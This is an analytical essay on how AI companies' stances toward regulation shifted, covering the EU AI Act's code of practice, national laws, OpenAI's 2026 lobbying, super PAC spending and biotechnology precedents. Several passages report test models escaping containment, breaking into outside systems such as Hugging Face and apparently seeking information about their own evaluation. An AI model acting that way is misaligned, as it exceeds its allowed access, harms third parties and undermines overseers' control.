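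Mistral's main lobbyist, Cédric O, had changed from supporter to opponent. As France's digital minister in 2022, he said that Europe needed more AI regulation even if its rules then differed from America's. A year later he was working for Mistral and helped start a letter in which 150 companies said the Act would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported both episodes and said his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million. The bill had expanded since 2022 to cover models, so he may have honestly objected to the new text, but the shares are an obvious alternative explanation. Mistral was also negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. That is in tension with the argument that softer rules would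 help Europe compete with American companies.

Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, after 36 hours of talks. They kept binding duties for models but dropped much of what Parliament had proposed, including checks on fundamental rights. All developers of general-purpose models would have to meet transparency rules, and those with the most powerful models, identified mainly by training compute, would also have to manage wider risks. The Act left much of the detail to codes of practice.

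Mensch then called the Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's founder said it was fine after improvements "on the finish line". Both moved from opposition to acceptance after negotiators changed the text. But acceptance required little of them at the time, because GPT-4 was the only model above the computing threshold, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

The trade associations were harder to please. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which later opposed SB 53 unless it was amended, welcomed one change to the rules on high-risk uses. But it still warned that the Act could drive European AI companies away (Fortune, 2023).

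### A voluntary way to obey a binding law

The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

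Under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the Commission's AI Office helps companies and other groups write codes that explain how to meet these duties. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have written common rules itself, so a company that disliked the Act had a reason to help with the code. The 2024 version of the article also let the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the EU. The amended version drops that power, which removes one way a voluntary code could have become a more general rule.

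Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and more than 1,400 people from industry, universities, campaign groups and governments took part, according to the European Commission. The code appeared on 10 July 2025, about two months after the legal deadline. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, assess its most capable models against it and report the results to the AI Office.

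The main benefit of signing is simpler supervision, because the European Commission mainly checks whether signatories are following the code. It also promised not to fault them during the first year for failing to implement every commitment immediately. However, according to the code's text, published by the Future of Life Institute, adherence is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act.

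A company that refuses to sign the code must show in some other way that it complies with the law. The Commission expects the company to explain its methods, for example by comparing them with the code measure by measure, and warns that the company may face more requests for information and for access to its models. Lawyers quoted in Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* thought the code left important questions unanswered.

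Suppose, with invented numbers, that following the code would cost a company 30 a year, while using its own methods would cost 35, including 10 for the extra explanations and inspections. The company should sign. If its own methods cost 10 less, the total would be 25 and it should refuse. In either case it might prefer that the Act did not exist, so its choice shows only which way of complying is cheaper, not what it thinks of the law.

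### What the drafters softened

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained two commitments for all developers and 16 more for developers of models that posed systemic risk. The final code's safety chapter has ten. The drop from 16 to ten exaggerates how much the drafters softened the code, because they merged some commitments. They made a clearer concession in the third draft, where they dropped numerical performance indicators and relied on reporting instead.

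These changes did not satisfy the industry's associations, which said in March that "serious issues" remained and complained about copyright, transparency and "burdensome" outside risk assessments, according to Slaughter and May. The final code still provides for outside evaluators, but a developer can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified.

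OpenAI signed this European code in 2025, then in 2026 opposed the Massachusetts proposal for outside tests. The code's exceptions make the two positions easier to reconcile. Signatories also send their detailed reports to the AI Office, whereas evaluators in Massachusetts would publish their conclusions.

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced on 30 July 2025 that the company would sign the code. He said the final text served Europe's economic goals better than the early drafts had. He also said the Act and the code could still slow the development of AI in Europe. The redrafting probably helped to win Google's signature, but Walker's statement was far from an endorsement of the law.

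Some supporters of regulation wanted the drafters to take a different approach. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by ALLAI, a Dutch group that took part in the process, argued that established practice in AI safety often leaves out fundamental rights or treats them as a technical matter. A code close to what developers already do is easier for them to sign, but it keeps those omissions.

### Who signed and who refused

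The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two start-ups that had fought the binding rules in 2023, are also on the list.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety chapter. It said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and the copyright provisions went too far. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. By dividing the code into chapters, the drafters got a safety commitment from a company that might have rejected a single document.

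Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said on 18 July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Commission denies that the code goes beyond the Act and describes it as guidance that adds no obligations. Both can be partly right, because a general duty to reduce risk becomes more demanding once somebody writes down the steps. The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

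Meta's record elsewhere suggests that it objected more to the European code's legal consequences than to making safety promises. It had joined the White House commitments in 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and no regulator enforced either. The European code was also longer and covered copyright, so the comparison is imperfect.

The list of signatories has shrunk, but this matters little for frontier safety. The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026. By September one had joined and eight were no longer listed, all of them small organisations such as Lawise and Humane Technology. The lists give no reasons. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but they give up little by staying, because a company that left would still have to obey the Act and would lose the simpler supervision.

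### Pressure to delay the Act

On 3 July 2025, a week before the code appeared, more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to pause the Act's main obligations for two years. Mistral was one of them, and it signed the code later that month. So a company can accept a code as the best way to follow a law while still trying to postpone it.

The Commission proposed a partial delay to the Act in November 2025. The amendment, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. The table shows which deadlines moved. It draws on White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* and the Commission's guidance on the code.

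| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Duties for models already on the market by August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | No change |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
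| Duties for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had wanted the high-risk deadlines to depend on whether technical standards and other support were ready. A&O Shearman (2026) noted that the final text set fixed dates instead. Companies gained certainty but lost the chance of an open-ended delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and said that Brussels had only gained more time.

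The delay left the frontier rules in place, and the Omnibus extended the AI Office's powers to some products that developers build on their own models. The code may have helped. Companies could credibly say that they did not know how to comply with the high-risk rules, because many of the standards were unfinished. By the time of the Omnibus, developers of general-purpose models had a finished code that most of the large ones had signed, so the same complaint would have been less convincing from them.

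### The first enforcement

The Commission could not investigate or fine these developers until August 2026, a year after their duties took effect. It can now demand documents, test models, order changes and restrict a model's sale. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion. The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A think tank cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended having at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030.

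The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, wrote that supervision had been very cooperative until then. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he said officials now expected companies either to have signed the code or to have met the requirements of its three chapters in another way. If he is right, officials now judge even companies that rejected the code by its standards, and Meta's refusal to sign gained it less freedom than it may have hoped for.

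OpenAI and Anthropic still faced further questions after signing. After their models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests in the summer, the AI Office decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cited Euronews. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

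*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that many of its duties concern models on the European market, while the break-ins happened during testing. In November, three advocacy groups and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. In late November, the Commission was still gathering information.

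### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea made AI safety duties compulsory but delayed the penalties. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, includes safety duties for developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Companies had asked for more time to prepare, and the government gave them that time without letting any opt out. The EU similarly left a year between developers' first duties and the first possible fines.

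A grace period can make a law easier to accept, but that acceptance is weak evidence that opponents have changed their minds. A company that expects no fine this year has less reason to campaign against the law and may resume once the period ends. Korea's fines are so small that large developers may not bother campaigning.

In the United Kingdom, ministers relied on voluntary cooperation while repeatedly postponing a law. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's legislative plans, mentioned the idea but included no AI bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding within a year. By June 2025 ministers had delayed the law again and were planning a broader bill that would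 also cover copyright.

Developers had meanwhile been giving the government's AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, access to models for testing. This probably made a law seem less urgent, as the theory that private rules forestall public ones would predict, but its effect is hard to separate from those of other causes, including the copyright dispute and the Trump administration's hostility to AI regulation. With no bill to oppose, companies could praise regulation in principle without saying which duties they would accept.

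### From White House promises to state law

In July 2023 President Biden announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have their models tested internally and externally before release, to share information about risks, to protect model weights and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The commitments were to last until regulation covered largely the same issues, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

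SB 1047 gave these companies a chance to support such regulation in 2024, but only Anthropic moved visibly towards support. The bill went well beyond the voluntary White House commitments, so the companies could object without contradicting themselves. Still, their earlier promises evidently hadn't made them willing to accept a binding version on any terms the state offered.

Voluntary commitments helped shape later laws. Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, and their central promise, to publish a safety framework, became the main duty in SB 53. CSIS found that the strictest American bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. A company that already publishes a framework loses little when a state makes frameworks compulsory. This is the best argument for voluntary codes as a first step, and it applies even if nobody changes their mind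 about regulation.

A developer that expects legislators to copy its commitments into law has a reason to write vague ones. Companies can also use their signing of a voluntary code to argue against further rules, as when OpenAI asked California to accept the European code in place of the state's own requirements.

### When "voluntary" means compulsory

President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary system for giving the federal government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before their release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI already had testing agreements with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

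On 12 June the government blocked everyone except US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argued that the result was licensing in practice.

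The argument does not depend on the order's wording. A company may decline to share a model, but it knows that officials can use export controls to take the model off the market. If a forced withdrawal would cost the company $200 million, a 10% chance of one costs it $20 million on average, probably more than letting officials test the model for a month. These figures are invented, but refusing would look unwise across a wide range of plausible figures.

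Calling the system compulsory may go too far, for two reasons. Export controls are a separate legal power, and the government had used them this way against only one company. Cooperation also doesn't guarantee that a company's models won't be blocked, since Anthropic already had a testing agreement when the government blocked its models. Companies may cooperate mainly because they don't know what will happen if they refuse. The rules for reviewing models are secret, and only established developers have read them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. By contrast, before Meta decided whether to sign the European code, it could read the likely consequences of refusing on the Commission's website.

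### Acceptance without agreement

Europe's code postponed part of the dispute. In 2023 companies and governments argued about whether the law should cover models at all. Companies then argued about the code's wording and the Act's timetable, and by late 2026 the argument was about enforcement. The binding duties stayed in place throughout, so the delay did not give opponents what they had wanted in 2023. Legislators in Britain, who offered voluntary cooperation before passing a law, achieved less with it.

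Mistral is the clearest example of how far a code can move an opponent. It fought binding rules for models, called the compromise manageable, asked for a two-year pause and then signed the code. It could have done all this without changing its mind about regulation. A better test will come if the Commission finds that a signatory has broken the Act and orders it to change or withdraw a profitable model. Leaving the code would not cancel the order, so the company would have to decide whether to comply, challenge the Commission in court or campaign again for a weaker law.

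## Did the events of 2026 move companies more than redrafting did?

OpenAI changed its position more than any other large AI company in 2026, and events explain most of that change better than concessions do. The best-known event came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. That was too late to have started the change, because OpenAI had already endorsed compulsory audits in Illinois in May. Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and the main trade associations saw the same events but do not appear to have changed their positions in a similar way.

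### OpenAI's year in order

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April and said it was too powerful to release to the public. That month, OpenAI was still backing SB 3444, the Illinois bill with the liability shield (Tolomia 2026: *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). The table shows what followed, and its first date comes from X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026).

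| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | OpenAI disowns the liability shield and endorses SB 315, which requires yearly audits |
| 2 June | OpenAI proposes a federal law with compulsory testing before a model's release |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 18–19 August | OpenAI urges Massachusetts to copy the Illinois law |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to extend SB 53 to models in training |
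| 9 September | OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules and endorses four California bills |

The May endorsement surprised people who had fought OpenAI over earlier bills. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed over his work on SB 53, told Politico he would have expected the company to ask Illinois to copy the California and New York laws and leave out audits. He called OpenAI's earlier lobbying "extremely reactive and haphazard" and said its approach in Illinois looked more like a deliberate reset (*Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*).

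OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules in September was less of a change than it seemed, because its June proposal had already included them. According to Khan's line-by-line review in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), that proposal would have made developers submit their models to a federal agency for testing and hire an auditor every year. But the agency could not have blocked a release, and a developer could have gone ahead if the agency missed its deadline. Khan also warned that Congress might displace state laws years before the federal tests were ready.

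In July, agents running on two models that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, apparently looking for information about their own evaluation. The incident fell outside California's reporting rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. In August the company asked California to make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development. The legislative session was nearly over, so legislators had little time to act on the request that year.

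On 9 September, Lehane announced OpenAI's support for SB 813 and AB 1405, on AI assessors and auditors; SB 1119, on children's use of chatbots; and AB 1864, which makes gene-synthesis companies follow federal screening standards. He wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before and had changed its position after "reconsidering in light of the recent jump in capabilities we have seen".

OpenAI gave up little by making these endorsements. The legislature had already passed all four bills, so the company's support could no longer affect their wording or the votes. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day. Only SB 1119 puts direct duties on OpenAI, and the company had already written to Newsom on 28 August to support it. In that letter, OpenAI said the bill built on safety measures for young people that the company had long supported.

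### Which explanations fit the dates?

OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audits in May, more than two months before the break-in, so the break-in could not have started OpenAI's shift toward support. It very probably did prompt the company's August request, because OpenAI asked for a rule covering almost exactly that kind of incident.

The jump in capabilities that Lehane cited has a similar problem. His September post mentions Astra, a new model whose dangerous hacking abilities OpenAI announced in August. Astra may explain the September endorsements but not the one in May. Mythos came early enough to have influenced the May endorsement, and it had alarmed legislators in both parties. But when Lehane explained the company's state strategy to Politico that month, he gave political reasons.

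One of these events was the failure of the industry's campaign for federal preemption. Lehane gave a clear example of strategic support when he said of California, New York and Illinois that the question had not been "whether regulations were going to happen or not. It was what kind".

The failed federal strategy explains why OpenAI began supporting state laws, but it doesn't explain the audits. A company that wanted only matching laws would have asked Illinois to leave them out, as Calvin expected. Public opinion explains the audits better. Transformer reported that two polls in May found overwhelming support for mandatory safety testing, and Lehane told Politico that a role for government "gives confidence to the public" about AI. A sceptical public has more reason to trust an outside audit than a company's report about itself.

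OpenAI's own employees may also have mattered. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that staff were disappointed by the company's support for SB 3444, and that some confronted Lehane at a tense meeting in May. The account comes from one unnamed employee, and it isn't clear whether the meeting took place before the company's testimony on 12 May. But staff pressure would explain why OpenAI abandoned a bill it had supported only a month earlier, when little else had changed.

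Legal exposure is a weaker explanation. The family of a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT sued OpenAI in August 2025, when the company was still resisting state rules. Another family sued in May 2026 over a school shooting. More lawsuits should have made OpenAI want a liability shield more, but it gave one up. Eight state attorneys general sued the company in October over harm to minors, too late to affect any of the endorsements.

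Investors could have pushed OpenAI towards supporting AI safety laws or opposing them. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that the August request could help the company show investors that it favoured safe development. A company planning to sell shares to the public would value that, but it would also want to avoid new costs. The timing of OpenAI's endorsements does not suggest that a share offering caused them.

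The August request could also have hurt rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. This is doubtful while most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. The argument is stronger for large rivals. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In the two-firm model described earlier, a company that already bears such expenses and delays gains from any rule that imposes them on its competitor. This motive fits August better than May, because OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the break-in.

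OpenAI most likely changed its position in May because it had stopped expecting Congress to block state laws, and because public opinion and its own staff made a weak state law unattractive. Mythos may have added to both pressures. By September there were too many possible causes to separate, and Lehane named only the one that reflected best on the company.

### How much did redrafting matter?

SB 53 is the best comparison because its text stayed the same after Newsom signed it. The September 2025 amendments may explain why OpenAI accepted the law, but not why it asked California to make the law stricter a year later.

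In Illinois, redrafting may have helped. SB 315 began in February as SB 3261, which would also have made developers liable for some harms to children. By the time OpenAI endorsed it, the bill focused on catastrophic risks. The following week, legislators postponed the compliance deadline from 2027 to 2028, defined who could act as an auditor and clarified that the bill created no civil liability, according to *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026). These changes could not have won OpenAI's support unless it knew they were coming.

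The California endorsements are even harder to attribute to events alone. Legislators had removed the state commission from SB 813 two weeks before OpenAI backed it. OpenAI had also helped negotiate SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September as "Adam's Law". *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the talks were sometimes heated and also included Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law's duties because it does not allow users under 18.

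SB 1119 holds chatbot companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including encouragement of self-harm, yet OpenAI supported it. Although the company had earlier supported a liability shield in Illinois, it was willing to accept some new liability, at least when it could help write the terms.

The events of the summer did not make OpenAI accept every new safety duty. About a month after the break-in, it resisted the Massachusetts proposal to have outsiders test its models and publish their conclusions. Three days later, it asked California for a rule requiring developers to monitor their own models. Lehane wrote in a September post that OpenAI supported "independent audits" in Massachusetts, but compliance audits were the part of the proposal that Illinois already required.

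### The money spent against Alex Bores

Meanwhile, some of OpenAI's leaders were connected to a campaign against the kind of law the company now supported. Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in August 2025 to oppose AI regulation. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future $25 million, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each.

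Its main target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Politico put its spending against him at well over $1 million in May, and Fortune (2026) put it at more than $7 million by 17 June. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) gives a final figure of $8.2 million. Much of the money therefore seems to have been spent after OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. On 3 June, during the campaign, OpenAI (2026) listed the RAISE Act among the state laws whose approach it supported.

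Bores also had wealthy allies. A rival network, Public First, campaigned for tighter regulation. Its donors included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a connected nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculates that the two networks together spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so Leading the Future defeated the sponsor without getting a friendlier candidate.

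On 1 June, OpenAI answered questions about the super PAC Leading the Future in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). It wrote that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI" and that the company had never donated to a super PAC. It also said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directed Leading the Future nor had any view into its operations.

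Transformer found reasons to doubt that OpenAI and the super PAC were so separate. Lehane had advised on setting up the super PAC. The head of its advocacy arm, Build American AI, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project and that the corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future and OpenAI both denied that the company had given money. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Lehane had been consulted at the start but was no longer involved. OpenAI may be right that the company itself gave no money, but its statement left out Lehane's role.

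Employees kept up the pressure. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 October that Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give an expected second $25 million. Semafor's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026) attributed the decision to staff. The withheld donation is better evidence of a real shift than the September endorsements, because it means less money for the campaign against AI laws. But the decision came after the Bores primary, when the super PAC had already become an embarrassment.

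Leading the Future softened its public position. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after the Illinois legislature had passed it, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against the bill's sponsor. Neither bill had changed in a way that would explain the shift. Transformer suggested that the group was trying to satisfy both OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, whose positions had diverged. The group kept funding candidates who opposed strict AI laws, so its endorsements are weak evidence of what it wanted.

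Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter, and a spokesman for Ron Conway, another large donor, said Conway regretted giving to it. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races, which suggests that the groups now saw their support as a liability for candidates.

### Who stayed opposed, and why?

Andreessen Horowitz does not appear to have changed sides. The American Innovators Network, which it backs, opposed both the RAISE Act and SB 315, and the firm declined to comment when Transformer asked about its position in June. The trade associations did not follow OpenAI either. On 20 May, after legislators had clarified who could carry out audits, TechNet still objected to SB 315 because there were no national standards for auditors to apply. The Business Software Alliance still opposed SB 813 a month after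 the break-in.

Meta's position is less clear. It took part in the talks on SB 1119, but it does not appear to have endorsed SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. Politico reported in May that super PACs backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten California legislative races. Google also opposed the Massachusetts proposal in August.

Constantin reported that Meta and Anthropic disclosed breakouts by their models within days of OpenAI's. If embarrassment over a break-in were enough to make a company ask for stricter rules, Meta should have done so too. OpenAI, however, had already begun supporting state safety laws before the summer, and some of its employees were pressing it to go further. Any similar pressure inside Meta had no visible effect on its position.

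The American Innovators Network gave its reasons at the Illinois hearings. Its director, Jeremy Kudon, said that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers. The bill exempts those companies through its $500 million revenue threshold, but Kudon argued that this "is actually not that much money" as AI businesses grow. He also complained that Illinois had broken the principle that three states would follow the same framework in the first year.

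That complaint helps explain why the same events changed OpenAI's position but not its opponents'. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a broad AI law would cost either a large developer or an investor in start-ups 100. The developer believes that a narrow bill costing it 30 would prevent the broad law. If it sees a 20% chance of the broad law, it expects to lose 20 without the bill, so it opposes the bill. When a scandal raises the chance to 40%, that expected loss rises to 40, so it supports the bill. The investor would pay nothing under the narrow bill but believes that passing it would make the broad law 10 percentage points more likely. It therefore expects to lose 10 more with the bill than without it, both before and after the scandal, and remains opposed.

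The investor's belief has some support. Within a year of California's law, Illinois had used it as the basis for a stricter one. In Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said that stronger state laws also gave safety advocates "a stronger hand to play" in Congress. An investor who fears broad regulation therefore has a reason to fight even a mild state bill.

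Trade associations have a further reason to keep their positions. A break-in at one member's laboratory does not change what the others stand to gain or lose. OpenAI could reverse its position within a month, but TechNet would have had to persuade member companies that had no comparable incident, no protesting staff and perhaps no frontier model.

Opponents with enough money can also try to make strict laws less likely instead of adapting to them. Andreessen Horowitz was the largest donor in the 2026 midterms, giving $115.5 million, according to a New York Times analysis that Transformer cited in May. Leading the Future still had more than $20 million in October. Hashim and Irwin expected its remaining donors to regroup with a more partisan plan for 2028. Donors who think they can win in 2028 have less reason to compromise now.

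## What moved opponents in biotechnology?

Food companies fought mandatory labels for genetically modified ingredients until Vermont passed a labelling law, and then backed a federal one. Drug companies resisted paying for government reviews until the fees funded faster decisions. Biologists became less supportive of regulation, asking for limits on their own experiments in 1974 but lobbying against a federal law in 1977. The case closest to AI is gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order. Companies that had written their own safety code came to support mandatory screening of orders.

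| Case | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1974: biologists call for a pause in some experiments | 1977: many biologists lobby against federal legislation |
| Childhood vaccines | 1983–85: manufacturers resist a compensation fund that leaves families free to sue | 1986: a fund passes with limits on lawsuits, and manufacturers accept it |
| Drug review fees | 1980s: drug companies oppose fees | 1992: their main association backs fees tied to faster reviews |
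| Genetically modified food | 2012–14: food companies pay for campaigns against state labels | 2016: they back a federal disclosure law |
| Gene synthesis | 2009: companies adopt a voluntary code | 2026: several endorse compulsory screening |

### Recombinant DNA: a reversal away from law

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some feared that bacteria carrying a toxin gene or part of a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to put off the experiments that worried them most. The following February, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions matched to its estimated risk.

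The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of this research, issued guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of laboratory containment, required weakened bacteria for some experiments and banned others. Institutions that broke the rules could lose NIH money, but the guidelines did not bind private companies.

Legislators wanted to close that gap. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already halted the riskier experiments for several months. In 1977, members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission to regulate the research, while still allowing local governments to set stricter rules.

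Biologists organised against the legislation. The American Society for Microbiology coordinated much of the lobbying, and 137 scientists at a research conference signed an open letter warning Congress against needless restrictions. Stanley Cohen, who had signed the 1974 letter, now criticised the legislation too. Kennedy dropped his bill in September 1977, the remaining bills failed in 1978, and NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of that year.

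New evidence had weakened the case for a law. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist and one of the more cautious scientists, spent many months building a strain of *E. coli* that could not survive outside the laboratory. In April 1977 he wrote to the director of NIH that even the ordinary laboratory strain, K-12, posed no real danger when it carried foreign DNA. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, that June concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. Cohen and a colleague then reported that bacteria could cut and join DNA from different species inside their own cells, which suggested that similar recombination had long occurred in nature. Kennedy cited this result when he withdrew his support.

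The evidence was narrower than the conclusions people drew from it. Cohen's bacteria had absorbed the foreign DNA after laboratory treatment. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Biology or Molecular Politics?* (1986) that the scientific meetings had focused on whether K-12 could start an epidemic and paid less attention to other hazards, such as those to laboratory workers. In her account, biologists who wanted to avoid regulation presented a limited finding as a general reassurance.

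Self-regulation also helped the scientists, because they could tell Congress that rules already existed and that most laboratories followed them. But in 1977 senators held a hearing at which they questioned researchers from the University of California, San Francisco, who had used a DNA carrier before NIH certified it. Still, nobody had fallen ill, and by the end of the year scientists could also point to a human hormone made by engineered bacteria, so the benefits had begun to look more concrete than the danger.

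Not all of this was a change of side. The 1974 letter asked for a pause and an assessment, not a statute, and a scientist could consistently support the NIH guidelines and oppose Kennedy's commission. Some of the lobbyists would have accepted a mild federal law that overrode local rules. Curtiss is the best evidence of a real change of mind, because he had spent months on precautions that he then judged largely unnecessary.

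### Childhood vaccines: a fund in place of lawsuits

In April 1982 a television documentary linked the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough to brain damage in children. Parents who believed the vaccine had injured their children formed a group called Dissatisfied Parents Together. Makers of the vaccine had faced nine lawsuits between 1978 and 1981, but by the mid-1980s they faced more than 200 a year, according to the US Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the three American companies selling the vaccine withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. By 1986 a dose that had once cost well under a dollar cost about $11, most of it set aside for lawsuits.

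The parents and the manufacturers both wanted a compensation fund but disagreed about whether families should keep the right to sue. Senator Paula Hawkins introduced a bill in 1983 with the support of the parents' group and the American Academy of Pediatrics, whose members were also worried about lawsuits and shortages. It would have let families apply to the fund or go to court. Manufacturers objected that they would pay for the fund and still face lawsuits. They wanted the fund to be the only remedy, and the parents refused.

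Congress settled on a compromise in the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. A family must apply to the fund before it can sue. The family does not have to show that anybody was careless, and if the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time after vaccination, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. The fund pays for care and lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. A family can reject the award and sue, but a manufacturer is not liable for unavoidable side effects if it made the vaccine properly and gave adequate warnings.

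The parents' group accepted this version. It kept a route to the courts and met the group's request that doctors be required to record and report serious reactions. Manufacturers got much of the protection they wanted, but not a complete bar on lawsuits. It is harder to tell how keen each company was on the final text, because Congress passed it in a package that also let drug companies export medicines not yet approved in the United States. President Reagan signed the package in November 1986 despite what he called serious reservations about the vaccine fund. The fund could not start until Congress found money for it, which it did a year later with a tax on each dose.

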